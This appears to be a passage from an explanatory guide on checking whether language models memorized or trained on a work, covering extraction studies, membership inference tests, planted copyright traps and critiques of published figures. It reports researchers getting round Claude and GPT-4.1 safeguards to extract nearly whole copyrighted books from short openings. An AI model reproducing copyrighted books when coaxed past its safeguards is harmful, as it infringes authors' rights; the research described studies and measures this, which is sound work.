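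Detectors make mistakes on ordinary images too. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, and 66 of those errors were false positives. The misjudged images tended to be more heavily compressed. *Déjà VAE* (2026) also finds that detectors lose accuracy on files re-saved in ordinary ways, and warns that a false accusation can harm someone. For example, a platform could dismiss a photojournalist's genuine picture of a war crime as fake.

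### Restricted information that has been restated

Organizations often protect sensitive information by limiting who can open the document that contains it, marking its pages, and scanning outgoing mail for the marking or the file's hash. These controls help against someone who forwards the document, but they fail once a model has restated its content, because the new version has a different hash and no marking.

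Suppose a water company has a memo marked "Restricted" about a flaw in its pump controls. An employee pastes it into a chatbot, asks for a short explanation, and posts the answer on a public forum. A filter that looks for the marking would block the harmless cover page and let through the summary that explains the flaw:

| Text | Marked "Restricted"? | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
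| The memo's cover page, with its title and date | Yes | Nothing harmful |
| A summary that names the controller and explains the flaw | No | Interfere with the pumps |
| A summary that says the controls need replacing | No | Very little |

Secrecy rules already cover information that has been reworded. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, people who paraphrase or restate classified American information must mark the new document to match the original. But they can only do this if they know where the information came from, and a colleague who receives an unmarked summary may not.

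A reviewer therefore has to judge what the text would let a reader do that they couldn't do before, how bad the result could be, and whether the text gives working detail or only a general idea. She should also check whether the information is already easy to find. If the controller's manufacturer has published the flaw and a fix, removing the summary would achieve little. Few moderators can answer such questions about water systems or pathogens, so a platform needs specialists it can consult quickly.

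Whether the text is dangerous and whether someone leaked it are separate questions. The water company may want to discipline the employee even if the summary is harmless, and it would need access logs or chat records to do so.

### The cost to science and reporting

Critics argue that judging content suppresses legitimate science and reporting. A paper on how a virus spreads may help people make vaccines and also help someone misuse the virus. Security researchers publish flaws so that owners will fix them, and a reviewer who considered only what a text enables might remove these warnings. News reports quote propaganda to explain it. ISD's report on jihadist videos includes stills from them, which a classifier that looked only at images might well flag.

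People can also use wrongful removal to attack others. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) describes people who silence journalists with false copyright claims. Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher there, says that review systems accept claims "based on superficial evidence" and leave the victims to disprove them. These cases involve copyright complaints rather than classifiers, but a journalist whose report a classifier has removed would face a similar burden.

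The usual reply is that the older filters have the same problem. A documentary that reuses a propaganda video can match its hash, and an official can mark a document "Restricted" because it is embarrassing. A reviewer who judges content can at least consider who published it and why, which a hash match doesn't reveal.

This reply is convincing for narrow rules, such as a ban on working instructions for causing mass casualties, because few news reports need that level of detail. The reply is much weaker for propaganda, because one account can post a clip to recruit people while another posts the same clip as evidence. In such cases, a platform could often label the post or stop recommending it instead of removing it, and let the author appeal to a person who knows the subject.

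A platform can also test a classifier on genuine news reports before turning it on, to see how many it would wrongly flag. If the classifier flags 40 of 1,000 reports about extremism, its false positive rate for that kind of reporting is 4%, even if its rate for all innocent posts is only 0.1%.

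## Testing whether a model has memorized a work

The checks so far have started from a suspicious article, program, proof or image. An author without such an item may still suspect that a model has memorized her work. She can test the model directly by giving it part of the work and seeing whether it produces the rest. Suppose a novelist published a book about a lighthouse keeper in 2015 and wants to know whether a chatbot has memorized it.

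### Memorization, extraction and market substitution

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) separates three things people often mean by "memorized." Memorization concerns what the weights store, and extraction concerns whether the model outputs that content word for word, or nearly so. Market substitution means that a copy is close enough and complete enough for someone to use it instead of buying the original.

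Memorization without extraction means that a chatbot's weights store a chapter of a novel but no prompt makes the chatbot output it. Outputting 200 words of the chapter would be extraction, but nobody would read those words in place of the novel.

Extracting a passage from a model is strong evidence that the model memorized it, and shows that the passage was in the training data in the same or nearly the same wording. It doesn't show that the whole book was there, because a single paragraph may have come from a review or a publisher's web page. Models memorize only some of their training data, so a membership inference test may detect a work that the model never reproduces.

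### Running the test

The novelist should choose her passages before she sees any output, so that she can't select only the ones the model reproduced. She should take them from all parts of the book, because a model may have memorized some chapters and not others. Song lyrics, epigraphs and lines that reviewers quoted are poor choices, since the model could have learned them elsewhere. Researchers usually take a passage of 100 tokens, give the model the first 50, and compare its continuation with the other 50.

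A prompt that tests for memorization must not contain the answer. In an extreme example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, OLMo 2, passages from Wikipedia and asked it to repeat them exactly. It repeated 70.1% of the passages that were in its training data and 70.6% of newer ones that were not, so its success had nothing to do with memorization. They also used a modified version of a published program to find short prompts that make a model produce a chosen quotation. The program succeeded with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about the shots you don't take, and also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of its words.

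So the novelist should not describe the scene she hopes the model will reproduce. She should also turn off web search, which apparently supplied the copied sentences in the Times book review.

Next she should send the same prompt many times, each in a new conversation, and keep every answer, because a chatbot usually picks each token partly at random. Many studies instead build a single continuation from the most likely token at each step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss memorized text. In its example, the correct token ranked second at one point, so the single continuation diverged from the passage there. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

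She then aligns each answer with the book using software that finds runs of identical words. Requiring an exact match undercounts memorization, since a copy with one changed comma would count as a failure. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) examined a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in an early Llama model. The model had a 14.3% chance of producing the passage exactly, and a 35.8% chance of producing either the exact passage or one of two slightly different versions. For longer outputs, a reasonable rule is to join two matching runs if only a word or two separates them, and to count only the words that match.

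#### Why the minimum is 50 tokens

The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A shorter match may only show that the model writes fluent English. If a model could predict each next token of an unfamiliar passage correctly 90% of the time, it would get five in a row right 59% of the time and ten in a row 35% of the time, but 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time. Most prose is much less predictable. At 50% per token, the chance of getting 50 in a row right is less than one in a quadrillion.

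The passage also has to be distinctive. A standard copyright notice can exceed 50 tokens, and a model that reproduces one could have learned it from any of thousands of other books.

#### Running the same test on reference texts

Finally, the novelist runs the same test on reference texts, which the model can't have memorized because they weren't in its training data. Everything else should stay the same, including the type of text, the prompts, the number of attempts and the matching rule. In *Extractable Memorization*, Cooper and colleagues did this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended:

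| Length of the match | Training passages reproduced | False positive rate, from reference passages | False positive rate as a share of the training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

Someone who tested only the training passages with 10-token matches would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. At 50 tokens, only one reference passage matched, and it turned out to have been in the training data, so the actual false positive rate at that length is probably lower than the rate in the table.

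The novelist's best reference text would be a novel she published after the model's training ended. She should first remove any quotations it contains. The researchers used *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the reference text for *The Hunger Games*, by the same author, and had to allow for its repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen. Some authors have no suitable later book. A test of Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, would have to use recent mysteries by other authors, and the examiner should say so when reporting the result.

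The number of reference passages limits how strong a claim she can make. She can score each passage by how readily the model produces it. If *N* is the number of reference passages and *r* is the number that score at least as high as the passage from her novel, then

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (*N* + 1)

is the chance that a comparable passage the model hadn't memorized would rank so high. With 99 reference passages, none of which scores as high, *p* is 1/100. With only 19, it can't fall below 5%. This applies to each passage separately, so if she tests 500 passages and accepts every one with a *p* of 1% or less, she should expect about five false hits even if the model has memorized nothing.

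### How many attempts it takes

Probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues introduced, measures how likely a passage is to come out instead of whether it came out once. If one attempt succeeds with chance *q*, it fails with chance 1 − *q*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For example, if *q* is 0.01, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 299 attempts give 95%. The number of attempts rises quickly as *q* falls:

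| Chance of success in one attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 16.2% (the example from Hayes and colleagues) | 17 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10⁻²¹ | About 3 × 10²¹ |

An examiner can calculate *q* for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without making all these attempts. She runs the passage through the model once and multiplies together the probabilities it gives each correct token. Companies that offer chatbots rarely reveal these probabilities, so for their models she usually has to estimate *q* by counting successes.

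The last row of the table is a real case from *Extractable Memorization*, in which Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorized Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the reference book. By that standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, although some of those passages had a probability of only about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting one of them would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model would reproduce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

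If the examiner wants to know whether the model stored the book, the relevant figure is 68.5%, however hard the text is to extract. The difficulty does matter if she wants to know whether readers could get the book for free. The 12.3% figure is closer to answering that question, but it is still too high, because no reader would make 100,000 attempts at each paragraph, and one without a copy of the book couldn't tell which attempt was right.

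For private data, a low success rate can still be dangerous. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief can check a credit card number by other means, so one success in many attempts may be enough. Even if *q* is only 0.1%, the model will reproduce the passage about a thousand times if users send a suitable prompt a million times.

### Whole books from open-weight models

Before *Extractable Memorization*, much of the same team tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of completing it exactly.

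By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book. The researchers used a method without randomness, so the result didn't depend on chance.

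These results don't fit either side's usual argument in court. Authors have described models as giant copying machines, and companies have said that models hold only statistical correlations. Llama 3.1 70B stored some books almost completely, but an author can't assume from the Harry Potter result that it stored her own book. *Extractable Memorization* found that the same model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. All three books were in Books3, a pirated collection in the model's training data.

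### Whole books from commercial chatbots

Companies train chatbots not to recite copyrighted books and often also filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether chatbots could still be made to reproduce these books. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from four commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized.

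Each main run gave the model only a short piece of the book's opening, usually a sentence or two, and the model had to supply everything else. The researchers counted only nearly exact runs of at least 100 matching words, which is well above the usual minimum of about 37. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest run, in words | Cost of getting the model to continue |
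|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, but the researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. For each model, they used different settings and reported the run that extracted the most, so the table doesn't show which model had memorized the most. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other runs extracted 10% or less.

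A small percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. Grok produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero for extraction on the same book, although its output reused the book's characters and events. Copyright can cover more than exact wording, so an examiner should compare that output with the book by hand.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues also tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended. As expected, none of the models could continue its opening. But this was only one book, and it never reached the stage at which the researchers asked the models to keep going. The length of the matches is better evidence of memorization, because fluent guessing could not plausibly produce 6,000 words of Harry Potter.

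Neither copy is a good market substitute for someone who just wants to read the book. Few people would pay $120 for an imperfect copy of a novel that a bookshop sells for much less. Gemini's copy cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, but nearly a quarter of the book's words were missing or too badly altered to count.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) made a much larger claim, that three commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of copyrighted books after some additional training. The figure also appears in the paper's abstract for ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

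The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors. For each passage, they gave a model a detailed summary and had it try 100 times to write the passage in full. A word of the book counted as covered if it fell within a run of five or more words that matched any of the attempts. An attempt could match text anywhere in the book. To avoid counting text that the model had copied from the summary, they removed five-word sequences that also appeared in the prompt.

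#### Cooper's objections

In September 2026, Cooper published a detailed critique of the paper. It accepts that the models recited some long passages, up to about 460 words in one attempt, but disputes the 85–90% figure. Cooper co-wrote all the other extraction studies described here, including two with competing measures of coverage, and says that people planning lawsuits had asked about citing the paper.

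Cooper's first objection is that five words are far too few. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could turn up in any novel, and each book was tested with tens of thousands of attempts, any of which could match it. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no attempt matched more than 20 words in a row from the passage it was supposed to reproduce.

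The second objection is that the summaries could give away the original wording. Suppose the lighthouse novel contains the sentence "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp before dark." The summary might read "Before dark, Mara carries oil up the stairs to the lamp." A model that expands this into "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp" has matched eight consecutive words. All of them except "carried" were in the summary, but the summary shares no five-word sequence with the match, so the filter would remove nothing.

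Third, Liu and colleagues did not run the full test on books published after the models' training ended. Their other controls varied the additional training but used the same books. In one control, which the paper described as showing "near-zero extraction", GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. It is inconsistent to interpret 19.4% as near zero in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

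Cooper also disputes the suggestion that the output could replace the books. The matches are scattered and out of order, and only someone who already has the book could write the summaries or put the pieces back together. The paper doesn't report its costs, but Cooper estimates about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 per book.

#### What the revised paper adds

Liu and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but a revised version of their paper includes three checks that bear on the objections.

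A breakdown of the covered words by run length largely confirms Cooper's first objection. In the group of tests with the higher average, the models covered an average of 48.5% of a book, but 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Another 6.1% were in runs of 20 to 49 words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The share that meets the 37-word standard is therefore between 5.6% and 11.7% of the covered words, or about 3–6% of an average book.

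The second check compares 30 of the books with text the models wrote from summaries of unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% for the same 30 books in the main test, so unrelated text would get nearly a third of the main score. The true share of false matches could be higher, because a summary of the right book can leak its wording, and this check used only summaries of other books. A test on newly published books would include that leakage.

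In the third check, a more direct test for leakage, Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its passage and the length of the longest match the model produced. This is some evidence against leakage, but leakage would mainly add short matches, and the check uses only the longest match for each passage. Cooper had already agreed that leakage couldn't explain the very long matches.

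Cooper seems right about the headline figure, which nobody should cite as the share of a book that a model has memorized. As Cooper accepts, many short matches could in principle together be good evidence, but only if a proper control showed how many to expect by chance. The revised paper contains strong evidence for particular books. Matching runs of 50 words or more in GPT-4o's output cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, far too much to explain by coincidence or summary.

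### What a negative result leaves open

If the novelist runs the whole test and the chatbot never produces a long match, the developer may not have trained the model on her book. Or the model may have trained on the book without memorizing it, as seems to have happened with *Killer Instinct*, in which only one passage scored above the reference text.

The model may also have memorized text that her prompts didn't bring out. In the main test by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter. When the researchers started again from the opening of each chapter, they extracted more of the book. GPT-4.1 also sometimes refused a request and then complied with the same request later. A refusal is therefore evidence about the chatbot's safeguards at that moment, but it says very little about whether the model memorized the text.

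A negative result would not rule out data laundering, because the model might have memorized a paraphrase of the novel instead of the author's sentences.

If 299 independent attempts with the same prompt all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 1%. That applies only to the passage, prompt and version of the chatbot tested.

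## Testing whether a work was in the training data

A developer may have trained its chatbot on the lighthouse novel even if the chatbot never reproduces it. Membership inference looks for a fainter trace than extraction does. It relies on a model's tendency to assign slightly higher probability to its training texts than to comparable texts. The tester measures this without having the model generate any text. She normally needs the probability of each token, so most research on these tests uses open-weight models.

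### Three ways to score a sentence

Suppose the novelist tests the sentence "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp before dark." She also has a reference model, a similar model trained without her book. The table treats each word as one token and uses invented probabilities. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability.

| Word | Probability in the tested model | Surprise | Probability in the reference model | Surprise |
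|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 2% | 3.91 | 1% | 4.61 |
| carried | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 |
| the | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| oil | 4% | 3.22 | 1% | 4.61 |
| up | 20% | 1.61 | 20% | 1.61 |
| to | 40% | 0.92 | 40% | 0.92 |
| the | 80% | 0.22 | 80% | 0.22 |
| lamp | 25% | 1.39 | 10% | 2.30 |
| before | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| dark | 30% | 1.20 | 20% | 1.61 |
| **Average (loss)** | | **1.85** | | **2.19** |

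The simplest test flags the sentence as likely training data if the model's loss on it, 1.85, is below some threshold. A reference-model test subtracts that loss from a reference model's loss on the same sentence. Here the difference is 2.19 − 1.85 = 0.34, and a larger difference is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the sentence.

Min-K% is the average log-probability of the least likely K percent of tokens. It leaves out the more likely tokens because any fluent model can predict "to the", whether or not it was trained on the book. If K is 20, the least likely tokens are the two words "Mara" and "oil", and the score is (−3.91 − 3.22) / 2 = −3.57. A score closer to zero suggests that the book was in the training data.

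Loss by itself mostly measures how predictable the writing is. Suppose "He went to the door and opened it," from a novel published last week, has a loss of 1.2 in both models. The loss test would rank it as more likely to be training text than the sentence about Mara. The reference-model test would correctly give it a score of zero. Ideally, the two models would differ only in whether the novel being tested was in their training data, but an outsider almost never has such a reference model.

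### How a test can look accurate by detecting dates

To measure a test's error rates, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes the first group from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the second from pages created after the start of 2023. The two groups therefore differ in age as well as in training status.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that tests can score well without consulting a model. One of their tests looks for dates in each text and guesses "training data" if they all fall before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 52.3% of the training texts, while the best published test that did use a model caught 43.2%. Another test, which learned which words were typical of training texts and which of other texts,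 caught 94.7%.

They found similar flaws in seven other benchmarks. Even a gap of one month can be enough. Papers posted to a research archive in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4", a model OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference whose deadline was also in March.

The novelist's later novel was a good control in the memorization test, but it may be a poor reference text for membership inference. That method relies on small differences in average surprise, and the later novel might be harder to predict just because its characters use newer slang.

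Cleaning the data can also make the training data differ from the reference texts, even when researchers split the two at random. Developers often deduplicate training data, which means removing repeated passages. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with two copies. If both copies land in the training data, deduplication leaves one. If both land among the reference texts, and researchers check those only against the training data, both remain.

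Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing models partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the texts a model had already processed were comparable to those it had not yet reached. Programs that ignored the model could no longer tell the two groups apart. The published tests, including loss and Min-K%, also could not tell them apart on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513.

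Mismatched reference texts can make a test look better or worse than it is. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared matched and unmatched collections and found that a test's AUC could change by as much as 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of a loss-based test by 0.29 and lowered that of a closely related test by 0.31. An examiner therefore can't correct for a mismatch by assuming the true result is somewhat weaker.

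### How much one exposure reveals

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that most texts are seen only about once in pretraining. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the trace a single exposure leaves. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the training data and its order. They paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own version, trained without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference model.

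The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85% of the pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's, which shows that training left a trace. But documents varied so much that the trace seldom identified any particular one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reference-model test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Tests without a reference model never detected more than 1.6%.

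The next table shows how much the reference model mattered. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a whole collection, at a 5% false positive rate.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | Not reported |
| The published model from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
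| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The nearly perfect reference | 0.767 | 13 |

A collection is easier to test than a single document because differences between documents partly cancel out in an average. This can help a publisher with dozens of books, but the novelist can't get the same benefit by splitting her book into 13 chapters, because the chapters share a style, a subject and most of their characters.

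#### When the whole collection is misleading

Averaging can't remove a difference that affects every document in the collection. The material that Banaei and colleagues inserted was mainly scientific papers, and training on it also made other scientific papers more probable. The gain for papers they left out was larger than the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. When they compared 13 of the left-out papers with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

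A threshold set on one collection can fail badly on another. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they caught 52% of the inserted Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the inserted papers, with 1% false positives. To set such thresholds, a tester has to know what kind of text she has and find comparable reference texts.

#### Repetition and larger models

A work is much easier to detect if it appears in the training data more than once. For scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These figures are rough, because each threshold for repeated papers depended on only one or two of the highest-scoring reference texts. A bestseller with many pirated copies online is therefore probably a better candidate for testing than an obscure novel with one.

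More reference models help only up to a point. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. They used a method called LiRA, which trains many reference models on random halves of a collection, so that only some are trained on a given text, and then checks which group the tested model resembles. Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the tested model was trained on its data once. For one small model, training twice on half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

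Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, which was only 0.68. One of them was Zlib, an old and simple method that compares a text's loss with its size after ordinary file compression. Results improved as models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters but changed little after that.

Results were much stronger on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, where Zlib reached an AUC of 0.99 with the largest model. On ordinary web pages, the better methods averaged about 0.62. The number of copies didn't explain the difference, and a good result on math problems is weak evidence of how well the same test would work on a novel.

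Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection, can also leave a stronger trace. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. The average AUCs were 0.90 and 0.94 when the test used each model's version from before fine-tuning as a reference, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 without it. This could help someone who suspects that a company fine-tuned a public model on her work, because the original model may be available.

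Direct access to the weights allows other tests. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model slightly to make a text less likely, then measures how the model's internal calculations change. It reports much better results than older tests. However, the models had been fine-tuned to memorize the training examples, and the reference examples included false statements and facts about later events. The results are therefore weak evidence that the test would work for a novel that appeared once in the pretraining data.

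Tests on image data have had similar problems. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. On properly comparable data, the AUC of every published test fell to about 0.51.

### What a guaranteed error rate guarantees

Some methods are designed to limit the share of accusations that are wrong. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, describes one. The method starts with the rank-based *p*-value from the memorization test, which measures how unusual a work's score is among reference texts. It then evaluates the works together to select which ones to accuse.

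Suppose a publisher tests ten books against 249 reference texts and wants at most 10% of its accusations to be wrong on average. It sorts the *p*-values from lowest to highest and compares them with a rising series of limits, 0.01 for the first, 0.02 for the second, and so on:

| Book, by rank | *p*-value | Limit | *p*-value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
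| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.0144 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.04 | 0.0360 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.200 or more | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.1200 or more |

The standard procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, finds the last book whose *p*-value is within its limit and flags that book and every one above it, which here makes three in total.

Liu and colleagues add an estimate of the share of the books that the developer used. Unused books have *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while used books rarely have values near 1, so the number of high values indicates how many books were unused. If the estimate is 40%, the publisher multiplies every *p*-value by 0.6. The fourth book then falls within its limit, and the publisher can accuse the developer of using four books.

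In one test, the target was for at most 5% of the method's accusations to be wrong, and 4.94% were, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But in one set of results with a 10% target, the method found only about 2% to 6% of the training texts, depending on the score it used. It found 86% in another test, but the target there allowed half of its accusations to be wrong.

The guarantee also requires the reference texts to be comparable to the works the publisher tests that were not in the training data. The experiment behind the 5% result met this condition because it used WikiMIA, in which all the texts outside the training data date from after the start of 2023. A publisher that compared books from the 1990s with reference texts from 2026 would not meet it, and an old book could get a low *p*-value because of its age.

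Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more fundamental objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. For the novelist, the relevant error rate is how often the test would flag her book if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that would mean retraining the model without the book, probably many times. Testing other books on the existing model doesn't measure this rate, because the model may behave oddly on hers for a reason other than having been trained on it.

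Zhang and colleagues also reject her unpublished drafts as reference texts, even though the drafts share her style and subject, because publication changes what other people write. Reviewers and fans quote the published novel but not the drafts, so a model can learn Mara's name from those quotations without being trained on the book.

The objection seems right for a single, already published work. Such a guarantee can still help a publisher decide which books to investigate, but a defendant could reasonably ask how anyone knows the reference texts are comparable.

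### Asking what a model knows about someone

Another kind of test checks whether the training data contained information about a person or organization, rather than a particular text. Zhu and Yang (June 2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, give a model a name and a few clues, then question it using techniques from police and intelligence interviews. A trained classifier compares the meanings of the answers and predicts whether the model was trained on information about that person. Because the test uses only written answers, it also works on chatbots that don't reveal their output probabilities.

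For people, the AUC reached 0.97. Results were weaker for organizations, and the share of true cases caught at a 1% false positive rate varied considerably between models. The theory behind the method also assumes that a model won't invent facts about someone who wasn't in its training data, which is doubtful because models regularly invent academic references.

The test would also give the novelist little evidence about whether her book was in the training data. A chatbot that correctly answers questions about her childhood beside a harbor or the novel's ending may have learned these facts from an interview or a plot summary. The method is better suited to a privacy complaint, in which a person wants to know whether a company's model has learned information about her from any source.

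### Marks planted before publication

An author who hasn't published yet can avoid having to find comparable reference texts. She generates 1,000 random strings, puts one chosen at random in the work and keeps the other 999 private. After a developer releases a model, she measures its loss on all 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, the chance that this string has the lowest loss is at most 1 in 1,000.

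The calculation is simple because she chose the string at random. Without training on the work, the model has no information about which string she picked, so each of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the published one. In general, if there are *N* strings and she counts any rank from 1 to *k* as a hit, then

false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Counting any rank in the top five as a hit would give a false-hit rate of at most 0.5%. She has to choose the cutoff *k* before running the test, and she should leave a dated copy of the full list of strings with someone independent, so that nobody can suspect her of choosing them afterwards. She should also report every model she tests. If she tested 50 models and reported only the one that ranked her string first, the chance of a false hit could be as high as 5%.

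Several weak results can combine into stronger evidence. If a writer plants a different string in each of three works, and the model wasn't trained on any of them, the chance that all three strings rank in the top 100 of their own lists of 1,000 is at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

The string can be a sentence instead of a row of digits. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) uses sentences written by a language model, ranging from fluent to nearly meaningless. A fluent sentence is less likely to bother readers, but the author must generate the private alternatives in the same way. If the published sentence were more natural than the others, a model might rank it first without having been trained on it.

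#### Deduplication and rewriting

A string that appears once often leaves too weak a trace to rank near the top. The original copyright traps therefore repeat the same string many times, but deduplication can reduce them to a single copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an author can avoid this by planting the original string along with many slightly different versions of it. A developer that also removes near-duplicates could still delete most of these versions.

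Rewriting is a greater threat. If a developer paraphrases the work before training, the new version may leave out the string or replace it with something ordinary. The published string then has no advantage over the other 999, and the test will probably find nothing. Deduplication and rewriting don't increase the risk of a false accusation, but they mean a negative result is almost no evidence that the developer didn't use the work.

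A positive result shows that some text containing the string was in the training data, but not where the developer got that text, because pirated copies and archived web pages would contain the same string.

#### Works that are already out

The novelist can't use this method on the 2015 edition of her book. She could pick one of its sentences and invent 999 alternatives now, but she didn't choose the published sentence at random from that list, so it might rank first because it is better written or because reviewers quoted it. She could plant a string in a new edition, but that would only help her detect training on copies of that edition, not on an old pirated copy.

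## Detecting training data that was rewritten first

In data laundering, a developer trains its model on a reworded version of a work. This can defeat the tests described so far, because they measure how well a model predicts a specific sequence of words. Suppose a rewrite of the lighthouse novel turns "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp before dark" into "At dusk Mara climbed the stairs, bearing fuel for the light." Training on the second sentence makes the model more likely to predict "bearing fuel" after "climbed the stairs", but barely more likely to predict "carried the oil".

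The table gives invented losses for three versions of the sentence. The tested model trained only on the second, and the reference model trained on none of them.

| Sentence | Loss in the tested model | Loss in the reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara carried the oil up to the lamp before dark." | 2.17 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| "At dusk Mara climbed the stairs, bearing fuel for the light." | 2.30 | 2.75 | 0.45 |
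| "At dusk Mara took fuel up the stairs to the light." | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.25 |

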